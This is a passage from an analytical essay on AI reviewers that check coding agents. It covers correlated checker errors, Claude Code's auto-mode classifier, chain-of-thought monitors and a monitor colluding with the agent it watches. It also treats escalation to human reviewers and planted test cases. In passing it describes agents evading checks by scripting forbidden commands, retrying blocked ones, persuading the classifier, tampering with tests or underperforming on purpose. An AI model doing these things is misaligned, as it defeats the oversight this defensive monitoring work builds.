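Retraining the same underlying model may not make its errors different enough. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues on reward models, which score other models' outputs. Panels of models that differed before their final training performed better than panels of models that differed only in that training, but even the better panels had failures that all their members shared. Gorbett and colleagues saw something similar when they trained two probes on separate halves of the data. The correlation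 between the two fell by 0.04 for one kind of probe and didn't fall for the other, and joint misses stayed the same.

A probe helps mainly by being more accurate than written answers. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector specifically to find false claims that two probes had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar data and between 0.64 and 0.66 on unfamiliar data. A more accurate kind of probe, trained only to separate true claims from false ones, was better at finding these shared errors on familiar data, with an AUROC of 0.90. Probes require access to activations, which a company that rents a closed model usually doesn't have.

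### What each checker sees

Changing the model doesn't help when the input lacks the deciding fact. To catch those cases, a checker has to see something different.

Giving a checker less information sometimes helps too. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the results of its commands. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier with a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". The design also protects against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page to hijack an agent, because the classifier reads the resulting command but not the planted text.

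Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the command results made the classifier worse on the set of overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read and contains more of the agent's own view of events. Removing the user's messages as well as the agent's messages and the command results gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

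The main drawback is that the classifier can't see where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. Another problem is that when one agent delegates work to a second agent, its instruction replaces the user's message, so everything the second agent does looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier on the instruction before the second agent starts.

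*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, supports showing the monitor more. It scored monitors by multiplying the share of real cases they caught by the share of harmless cases they let through, so random guessing scores 0.25. Monitors that saw only an agent's actions and final answers had middling scores. Those that saw only the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting, scored much higher, and those that saw everything scored highest.

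The results probably disagree because the tasks differ. Auto mode's classifier has to decide whether the user permitted an action, and the agent's account of that may be wrong. Many of Guan and colleagues' tests concern something the actions may not reveal, such as whether an agent chose a wrong answer on purpose. This is a good argument for using both kinds of checker. Anthropic points out that actions can expose an agent that hides its reasoning, and that reasoning may reveal an agent's intent when its actions look innocent.

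### Checks that follow fixed rules

Some useful checkers aren't trained models. A permission rule blocks or allows commands that match a pattern, and a test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A type checker confirms that code is free of certain errors, such as treating text as a number. A proof checker verifies every step of a mathematical proof, including a proof that a program meets its specification. Neither an agent's explanations nor gaps in a model's training data can affect these verdicts.

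A rule that misses most harmful actions can still be an excellent second checker if it catches the ones the reviewer misses. Suppose 8 of the 10 harmful actions that the reviewer misses each day are forced overwrites that it wrongly classifies as permitted by the user. The company adds a rule that blocks every forced overwrite unless the user asked for one by name. The rule catches those 8, plus 12 other harmful actions that the reviewer would have caught anyway. Alone, the rule misses 80% of harmful actions, but the pair misses only 2 a day, fewer than any pair in the table above. The error correlation is −0.5 because the rule is more likely to catch a harmful action if the reviewer misses it. The rule also raises a false alarm for every harmless forced overwrite that the user wanted but didn't name.

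Such a rule can specify a command and a target, but not what a user meant by "Clean up the PR". An agent can also get the same result in a way the rule doesn't list, such as writing a script that assembles the forbidden command. When a user turns on auto mode, Anthropic suspends any standing permission to run arbitrary scripts, because it would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Anthropic concedes that its list of such permissions will never be complete.

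Other fixed checks have gaps too. Tests cover only the inputs someone chose, and an agent may be able to tamper with the tests. Guan and colleagues gave agents coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so any agent that passed the tests must have cheated. A type checker accepts a correctly written command that deletes the live database. A proof checker could confirm that a script deletes exactly the branches on its list, but not that the right branches are on the list.

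### The strongest model or an older one

In March 2026, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor read whole sessions, including the agents' reasoning. Critics objected that the latest AI was monitoring itself. If the model ever began to scheme, they argued, the copy serving as monitor might choose not to report it.

A member of the monitoring team agreed that OpenAI should watch for such collusion and measure it, but defended the choice for now. Most of the misbehavior OpenAI saw was an obsession with completing the task, not a plan that a monitor might protect. OpenAI also had several monitors, including older models, read each session. Others in the discussion liked the mix but doubted it would be cheap, since some older models cost more to run than newer ones. A small model trained to imitate the newest one would be cheaper,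 but it might have the same faults.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the strongest model misses 10% of harmful actions by mistake and an older one misses 20%. If the company can run only one, the strongest is better unless it also colludes with the agent by deliberately approving more than about 11% of harmful actions. If the company runs both and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, 4.4% of harmful actions get past both. If the strongest model colluded every time, the older one would still catch 80%, provided that it didn't collude too.

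So the older model is useful mainly as a second monitor, and it may do that job better than its age suggests. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor caught more of a strong agent's behavior when it had more time to reason, and the extra time helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought.

### Combining votes that aren't independent

Blocking whenever any checker raises a flag works until there are too many false alarms to tolerate. The company then needs a rule for weighing the checkers' votes against each other. Standard methods give accurate checkers more weight, but treat the checkers' errors as independent.

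The standard methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. One of them, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, uses how often the judges agree to estimate each judge's error rates, without needing the right answers. It closed nearly 11% of the gap on one data set, but on another it did worse than a simple majority vote (70.7% against 72.0%). Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one data set and did worse than the majority vote on another.

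Ignoring the correlation between checkers can even make evidence that an action is harmless look like evidence that it is harmful. Suppose two checkers each flag 50% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones. If their errors were independent, two flags would favor "harmful" by 0.5²/0.1², or 25 to 1. But suppose they always flag the same harmless actions, perhaps because both react to the word "delete", and usually flag different harmful ones, so that only 5% of harmful actions get two flags. Two flags are then twice as common among harmless actions (10%) as among harmful ones (5%), so they favor "harmless" by 2 to 1.

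Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proposed a method that takes such patterns into account. It borrows the *Ising model*, which physicists use to describe magnets whose parts influence one another. If *J*ⱼ is 1 when checker *j* flags a case and 0 when it doesn't, the method calculates

log odds of harm = *b*₀ + Σ *a*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σ *b*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ

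The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second adjusts the result for each pair of checkers that both flag the case. In the example above, *b*ⱼₖ would be strongly negative. If the checkers influence each other's votes equally on harmful and harmless cases, the second sum is zero, leaving a weighted vote whose weights allow for the correlation.

In some theoretical cases, Balasubramanian and colleagues proved, a method that assumes independence does no better than always guessing the more common label, however many judges vote, while the error of the best rule approaches zero. They also tested ten judges on three practical tasks:

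| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independence assumed | Ising, shared pair effects | Ising, separate pair effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a text answer the question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

These gains are much larger than any that Kohli found, but the comparison leaves out the best single judge, which beat every combining rule on three of Kohli's four data sets. The method also needs a lot of data. With ten judges, the full version estimates 110 judge and pair effects, and the results above used between 1,000 and 3,000 cases. Those cases needed no labels, but both kinds of case were reasonably common. In the running example, 3,000 random actions would probably include no harmful ones, so the method couldn't learn about them. The company would have to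 fit it to a test set with many harmful cases and then correct for their true prevalence.

### Errors that every checker makes

If all the checkers make the same error, no rule for combining their scores can detect it from the scores alone. Suppose five checkers each give an action a suspicion score of 20 out of 100. The right score may be 20, or it may be 90 and every checker is 70 points too low. The scores and the amount of disagreement are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab proved this for any panel in August 2026 by showing that adding an amount to the true value and subtracting it from every checker's error leaves the scores unchanged. Finding the shared error requires either outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors are structured. The Ising method relies on such an assumption.

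Shared errors become more dangerous when an agent can keep trying. Choosing the attempt that the panel scores highest favors attempts that the panel overrates. Under the assumptions of Afrin and Shihab, the chosen attempt is overrated on average by at most √(2 ln *K*) standard deviations of the panel's error for *K* attempts, apart from any constant bias. This upper bound is about 2.4 standard deviations for 20 attempts and 3.7 for 1,000. An agent that rewrites a blocked command until it passes is searching in a similar way, so limiting retries protects against shared errors as well as stopping runaway sessions.

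Outside evidence can also be wrong. If the company compares its panel with one stronger model, it can't distinguish that model's random mistakes from a mistake the whole panel shares. Two outside sources can solve this if their errors are unrelated, which Afrin and Shihab find most believable when the sources work differently, such as an exact test and a separate model. Two models are a weaker substitute. When Afrin and Shihab used two models from different families as outside judges, the correlation between their scores was 0.42 on math problems, where an exact check was available anyway, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

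## Sending cases to human reviewers

When every model on a panel makes the same error, their scores can't reveal it, so some cases have to go to people. *Escalation* means passing a case from the AI reviewer to a stronger checker or a person. It reduces misses only if the harmful cases are sent and the people who receive them notice the harm. Choosing the cases is largely arithmetic, but getting people to notice one bad command among hundreds of good ones is harder, and most of the evidence on it is discouraging.

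### When the reviewer should decline to decide

A reviewer that can escalate has three options for each action: allow it, block it, or send it to a person. Under Chow's rule (1970), the reviewer chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose every wrong verdict has a loss of 1, every escalation has a loss of *c*, and the action has a probability *p* of being harmful. The expected loss is then *p* for allowing the action, 1 − *p* for blocking it, and *c* for escalating it. If *c* is below 0.5, the reviewer should allow the action when *p* is below *c*, block it when *p* is above 1 − *c*, and escalate in between. If *c* is 0.5 or more, it should never escalate, because the better of allowing and blocking has an expected loss of at most 0.5.

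To apply the rule, the reviewer has to know which side of each threshold a case is on, but not its exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where anything above 80% gets the same verdict, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. But *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off.

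In the running example, a miss costs $50,000 and a review costs $5. Suppose that wrongly blocking a harmless action costs $50 in lost work. If human reviewers were always right, the company should allow actions with less than a 0.01% chance of being harmful, block those above 90%, and send the rest to a person.

That range shrinks quickly once reviewers make mistakes. Suppose they recognize 80% of harmful actions and never stop a harmless one. Escalating then costs an average of 5 + 10,000*p* dollars, because reviewers miss 20% of harmful actions. Blocking costs 50(1 − *p*) dollars, which is less whenever *p* is above about 0.45%. The company should now escalate only when *p* is between 0.0125% and about 0.45%, and block without review above that.

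If a wrong block is less of a burden than a review, the range is empty and the company should never escalate. Claude Code's auto mode comes close to this, because a wrong block there usually leads only to a retry.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, which most models don't give. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) instead uses human labels to set a threshold that guarantees a minimum rate of human agreement with the verdicts a model doesn't escalate. Its models compared two summaries or two chatbot answers and predicted which one most people would prefer.

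The method starts with a measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues found that a model's own probabilities were far too high. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4's confidence differed from its real rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. The researchers cut this gap to about 10 points by having the model imitate several annotators. For each of up to five annotators, they showed the model a few of that person's past choices and asked it to predict that person's choice on the new case. The confidence is the average probability that these simulated annotators give to the winning answer.

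The next step is to find the lowest confidence at which the model can decide a case without a human reviewer. The user picks a target, such as 90% agreement with human labels, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. The method then takes a few hundred human-labeled cases and tries thresholds from the strictest downwards. For each threshold, it counts the disagreements among the cases above it and calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It stops before the bound exceeds the 10% disagreement that the target allows.

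Suppose 200 of the labeled cases are above some threshold and people disagree with the model on 12 of them. The measured disagreement rate is 6% and its upper bound is about 8.8%, which is below the 10% limit, so the threshold passes. A looser threshold lets in 250 cases with 20 disagreements. The measured rate is then 8%, but the upper bound is about 10.7%, so the method keeps the stricter threshold.

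Jung and colleagues also used models in sequence. A cheap model judges each case first and passes the ones below its confidence threshold to a stronger model, which passes the ones below its own threshold to a person. The researchers set each model's threshold using the labeled cases that the earlier models passed on, and divided the permitted 10% chance of failure among the models.

The test used real conversations with chatbots and a target of 85% agreement with people. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of all cases. The chain decided 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, just above the promised 90%. Accepting GPT-4's answer whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the target in only 0.1% of splits. People agreed with each other on 82% of the cases the chain declined, compared with 90% of those it decided, so the declined cases were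 harder for people too.

#### When the guarantee lapses

The guarantee assumes that later cases come from the same source as the labeled ones. Suppose the agents start using a new tool that accounts for 20% of next month's cases, and the reviewer is confident about those cases but right only half the time. Agreement then falls from 90% to 82%, and the confidence scores don't reveal the drop. Jung and colleagues tested a milder change by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time, although at the 85% target the models decided only 55% of cases. This suggests the guarantee may hold when new chatbots answer similar questions, but it is little evidence that it would hold against an attacker who searches for actions that the reviewer confidently clears.

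Agreement is also the wrong target when harm is rare, because a reviewer that allows everything would pass any of these tests. The company should instead use only harmful cases to set the threshold, and limit the share of them that the reviewer confidently clears. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that this share is below 1% takes about 300 harmful cases, with none confidently cleared.

### What disagreement between checkers leaves out

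A popular alternative is to run two checkers and call a person when they disagree. This can never catch a joint miss, because two checkers that both let an action through agree about it. With the earlier error rates, and a correlation of 0.39 for both misses and false alarms, an average day looks like this:

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Both checkers flag it | 84.5 | about 1,570 |
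| They disagree | 11 | about 4,860 |
| Neither flags it | 4.5 | about 993,470 |

If the company blocks the cases that both monitors flag and sends the cases they disagree on to human reviewers, the reviewers read about 4,870 cases to find 11 harmful ones, or one in 440. They never see the 4.5 harmful cases that both monitors miss, so even excellent reviewers can't catch those.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists view each mammogram and a third looks only if they disagree. Chen and Howe also cite earlier experiments in which, if one of two people missed a target, the other tended to miss it too.

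To find errors that all the checkers miss, the company needs to send some cases to human reviewers regardless of the checkers' results. It can send every action of a type that can't be undone, such as deleting a backup, and a random sample of what the checkers cleared.

### How many people the alarms need

The single reviewer in the running example raises about 4,090 alarms a day. If one person can check 200 a day, or about one every two and a half minutes, the company needs about 21 people. At the five minutes per alarm assumed earlier, it needs 43. With the cheaper threshold, which raises 14,090 alarms a day, it would need 71 people even if each checked 200 a day.

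These are minimum numbers. Twenty-one people can check 4,200 alarms a day, only 110 more than the average, so a slightly busy day leaves a backlog while agents wait. If the agents run all week and each person works five days, the company has to employ 29 reviewers.

Each person checks 200 alarms a day, of which about 4 are real. The staffing calculation assumes that the person gives all 200 the same attention.

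### People and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic tested this kind of attention in a study published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code users. An outside research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command ran nothing dangerous. The classifier judged the same commands.

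The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
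| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person to the classifier helped very little. Together they caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They caught only 6, so they did worse on the commands where the company most needed them. The error correlation was still only about 0.09, which again shows that a low correlation doesn't make a checker useful if it misses nearly everything.

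Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these rates compare different testers rather than the same testers as they tired. The classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands and leaves out how often the testers and the classifier stopped harmless ones. A developer guarding their own company's database would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but would have to refuse more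 than six times that share to match the classifier.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, an ideal user would approve 99.99% of actions. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

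Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn off review. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. A company that asks people to approve every action may therefore end up monitoring a smaller share of actions.

The study suggests that companies could let more harm through if they allow people to overrule the reviewer. In the running example, the reviewer flags 90 harmful actions a day and misses 10. If people who checked those alarms recognized only 13.6% of the harm, they would release 78 of the 90, and 88 harmful actions a day would get through instead of 10. People who know that a classifier has flagged an action should do much better than testers who saw an ordinary prompt, but the miss rate will still rise unless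 they recognize every real alarm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which are few enough to read carefully.

### Why people miss rare things

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the share of targets that people missed was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained one as when half of them did.

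Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from other things didn't measurably change, but people demanded more evidence before reporting one. This shift was large, averaging 1.8 standard deviations, and the analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results, which can mean that weaker findings went unpublished.

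Demanding more evidence before flagging a case can be reasonable when harmful cases are rare. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. In the standard model of such decisions, demanding more evidence could cut the false alarms to under 2% while raising the misses to 33%. If only 2.2% of cases are harmful, the reviewer's total error rate falls from 10% to about 2%. That is an improvement if all mistakes cost the same, but it greatly increases losses if a miss costs $50,000 and a false alarm costs $5 or $50.

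People miss a larger share of targets as the targets get rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

This is a good reason to let an AI reviewer sort the cases first. In the running example, someone who read every action would find one harmful action in 10,000, while someone who reads only the alarms finds one in 45, or about 2%. Most of the experiments in the analysis by Caruso and colleagues used prevalences of 2% to 5%, so the effect would still be strong for people who check these alarms. Those experiments involved searching pictures, and reading commands may be different, but the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests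 that it isn't very different.

Some of these misses happen because people get used to pressing "absent" and do it too fast, rather than because they judge poorly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their last response. Chen and Howe note that allowing corrections doesn't help with harder searches, but it is easy to try. A company could hold each approved action for a few seconds so that the reviewer can take the approval back.

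### What it costs to pay for attention

Economists reach a similar conclusion without relying on psychology. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more a company has to pay people to keep checking it. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In response, a company may delay adopting a better system, drop human oversight and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people attentive.

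Suppose the company pays for correct verdicts, the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and careful reading takes a person $1 worth of effort and always reveals the error. Someone who accepts every AI verdict without reading is right with probability 1 − *p*. Reading raises that probability by only *p*, so the reward for a correct verdict has to be at least 1/*p* dollars to make reading worthwhile. For the actions that the AI reviewer in the example clears, *p* is about 1 in 100,000, so the reward would have to be about $100,000 per action. For its alarms, someone who dismisses them all without reading misses real harm once in 45 cases, so a reward of $45 is enough.

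Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if reviewers' pay depends only on how accurate the final verdicts are, and rises with accuracy, the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. This applies to bonuses for overall accuracy and to random spot checks, because the AI will nearly always have been right anyway in the cases checked.

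Their solution is to plant cases where the AI's verdict is deliberately wrong and pay a bonus to anyone who catches one. If a share ρ of cases are planted and the bonus is *b*, a person who cares only about money chooses the effort *e* at which

ρ*b* · *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

Here *q*(*e*) is the chance that a reviewer making effort *e* catches an error, and *c*(*e*) is the cost of that effort. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so keeping reviewers attentive no longer gets more expensive as the AI improves. In the simplest example, *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, which gives *e* = ρ*b*. If 5% of cases are planted errors (ρ = 0.05) and reviewers earn $16 for each one they catch (*b* = 16), they catch 80% of errors, and the bonuses cost the company an average of 64 cents per case.

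This theory assumes that people know the rules exactly and respond only to money. Yin and colleagues used the same formulas to simulate the workers' effort in their experiments. Real reviewers also care about doing the job well and about taking the blame for a disaster. The Wharton summary argues on economic grounds that professional norms alone aren't enough, but it offers no measurements.

### One radiologist or two

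The best evidence that people and AI can divide the work well comes from the Swedish mammography trial, which randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination, as is usual in Europe. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

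The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 to 10, and radiologists looked at the images before turning the marks on. They had instructions to call back women whose examinations the software flagged as the riskiest 1%, unless the alarm was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

Almost 106,000 women took part. The detection and workload figures come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and those on interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings or within two years of the last one, from Gommers and colleagues:

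| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers, did 44% fewer readings, and called back almost the same number of healthy women. This may be surprising after the permission prompts, because a radiologist who saw a low score knew that the image very probably showed no cancer, and the low-prevalence effect and the incentive argument both predict carelessness in that situation. If radiologists did become careless, it wasn't enough to outweigh the benefits.

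The result on interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it only just did. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a range that includes zero. The new procedure is therefore unlikely to be much worse at preventing interval cancers, but the trial doesn't show that it is better.

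The improvement in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with AI and 93 without), so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared as interval cancers within the follow-up period. Some would have been found at the next screening, which makes finding them early useful, and others might never have caused any harm. Lång and colleagues mention such overdiagnosis as a possible side effect.

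The trial also tested the scores, the marks and the instruction about the top 1% together, so it can't show which of them contributed most to the benefit. All the readings took place at one Swedish unit with one brand of software, and the radiologists knew which group each examination belonged to.

Mammograms are easier to review than agents' actions. A radiologist looks for one disease and has years of training, and each image can be read by at least one radiologist, whereas people cannot read a million actions a day. The company could still copy the procedure for the alarms, having two people check each of the most suspicious tenth and one person check each of the others. That would take about 4,500 checks a day, or 23 people, compared with 41 people if two checked every alarm.

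### Keeping people attentive

#### Planted cases

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the X-ray machines at many airports insert test pictures of weapons and bombs into images of real luggage. This makes threats seem more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures how well each screener performs.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted cases improve detection of the real ones. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 extra displays with feedback to the 250 real ones led the students to find more of the real targets, with hardly any more false alarms. The results were the same whether the extra displays came in one block or were scattered among the others.

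When students had to look for two different letters, though, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that the planted displays drew people's attention towards things that looked like the planted target, but didn't make them search more thoroughly. So a company that plants only examples of deletions should not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing data leaks.

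Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result when they compared two observers per image with one observer who also saw many planted targets, keeping the workload the same. The planted targets raised the apparent prevalence from 4% to 44%. With images that resembled tumors, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial, though each of their experiments had only seven pairs of observers. The result is more encouraging for the company in the example, which should want people to flag more if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

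Planted cases have to look real. Yin and colleagues suggest two sources. One is correct AI outputs altered to contain an error, which are easy to make in large numbers. The other is mistakes the AI really made and people later corrected, which are harder to recognize as tests but fewer in number. For an AI that reviews agents, the real mistakes would be cases it previously missed, shown in prompts that, like those in Anthropic's study, can't run anything.

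If the company adds 10 planted cases to each reviewer's 200 alarms, the share of harmful cases that reviewer sees rises from about 2% to about 7%. The extra 210 checks a day require about one more reviewer. The planted cases also let the company measure directly how often reviewers miss harm. Five working days produce 1,050 results, enough to estimate a miss rate of 20% to within about 2.4 percentage points. A single reviewer has only 50 results in that time, and the margin of about 11 points is too wide to justify firing someone over one bad week.

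#### Feedback and other remedies

Feedback on every case can make reviewers more likely to miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found a larger low-prevalence effect in studies that told people after each answer whether they were right, presumably because people who keep hearing "correct, nothing there" learn that targets are rare. Giving feedback only on planted cases, as Becker and colleagues did in their experiments, looks safer.

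Several intuitive remedies have failed to stop people from missing a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which researchers showed people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, made them wait before answering, or filmed them as they worked. Filming improved detection overall but didn't remove the effect of rarity. Having two people search gave mixed results.

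*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the effect, which fits the economists' argument. It also cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each person looked for a different kind than when everyone looked for all kinds. A company could divide its alarms the same way, with one person checking deletions and another checking data leaving the network.

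Asking people about fewer, larger decisions may also help. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Many of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but the gap still suggests that people read a plan more carefully than the fiftieth request to run a command.

#### Samples of cleared cases

Planted cases keep people alert to the kinds of harm that the company already knows about. To find other kinds, some people have to read actions that the reviewer cleared. The experiments above give no reason to think that reading them keeps people attentive, and mixing them in with the alarms would make harm even rarer in each person's queue. Cleared actions belong in a separate queue, with its own planted cases to keep people attentive between real misses. Even among the most suspicious cleared actions in the running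 example, only one in 2,000 is harmful, so a person who checks 200 a day would see one about every ten working days.

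## Deciding whether an AI can hold the role

A company that has measured its AI reviewer's performance, added a second checker and sent some cases to people still has to decide whether the arrangement is good enough. It can decide by comparing costs if it can afford the losses from every miss, but if a single miss could ruin it, the decision depends mostly on what happens after a miss.

### What the misses cost

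The expected daily loss from misses is

volume × prevalence × joint miss rate × loss per miss

For the running example with one reviewer, this is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $500,000. An equally accurate second checker, with an error correlation of 0.39, brings the joint miss rate down to 4.5%. With $5 added for each false alarm, the daily costs are:

| | Misses | Loss from misses | Cost of false alarms | Total |
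|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100 | $5,000,000 | $0 | $5,000,000 |
| One reviewer | 10 | $500,000 | $20,000 | $520,000 |
| Two checkers, either can block | 4.5 | about $226,000 | about $32,000 | about $258,000 |

The second checker is worth having if it costs less than about $262,000 a day, or 26 cents per action. With only one checker, the company should run the agents only if the average action earns at least 52 cents, enough to cover the losses. If the average action earns 30 cents, the company should run the agents only with both checkers, and only if the second costs less than about 4 cents per action.

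But the $50,000 is an average. Suppose 999 misses in 1,000 cost $10,000 each to repair, and the remaining one costs $40 million. The average is still about $50,000, so nothing in the table changes, but 80% of the expected loss now comes from an event that happens about once in 100 days. A company that estimated its loss per miss from one month's records would have data on about 300 misses. There is a 74% chance that none of them would be a $40 million miss, and the company would then estimate $10,000 per miss, a fifth of the true figure.

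The average is even less useful to a company that can't survive a $40 million loss, because the company would fail before later good days could make up for it. The second checker cuts the expected loss by about half but only lowers the chance of ruin within a year from 97% to 81%. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes the same criticism of AI testing: a system can have an excellent average and still make a handful of extreme errors, and standard tests rarely reward anyone for searching for them.

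### Standards for accepting a reviewer

#### Better than the people who do the job now

Anthropic judged auto mode mainly by this standard, as in the test where the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands and human testers refused 13.6%. When it introduced the feature, Anthropic argued that a classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". It also acknowledged that a 17% miss rate is a big improvement for a user who had turned off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for one who reads every command carefully. It therefore advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

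This standard is easy to pass when the people are doing badly. It also compares miss rates, but the damage depends on how many dangerous commands get through. The testers' miss rate was about eight times the classifier's, so the classifier lets fewer dangerous commands through only if the agents attempt fewer than about eight times as many. A company that drops approval prompts so that hundreds of agents can work overnight could exceed that limit.

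An AI reviewer's errors might also be harder to notice than a human's, even if both have the same error rate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when developers train a model on human approval, the mistakes that survive are the ones people are least likely to notice. They were writing about AI systems that do safety research, but the same could happen to an AI reviewer trained on human verdicts. Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses, so one weakness affects every session, whereas a thousand human reviewers have at least somewhat different weaknesses.

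#### Below a fixed failure rate

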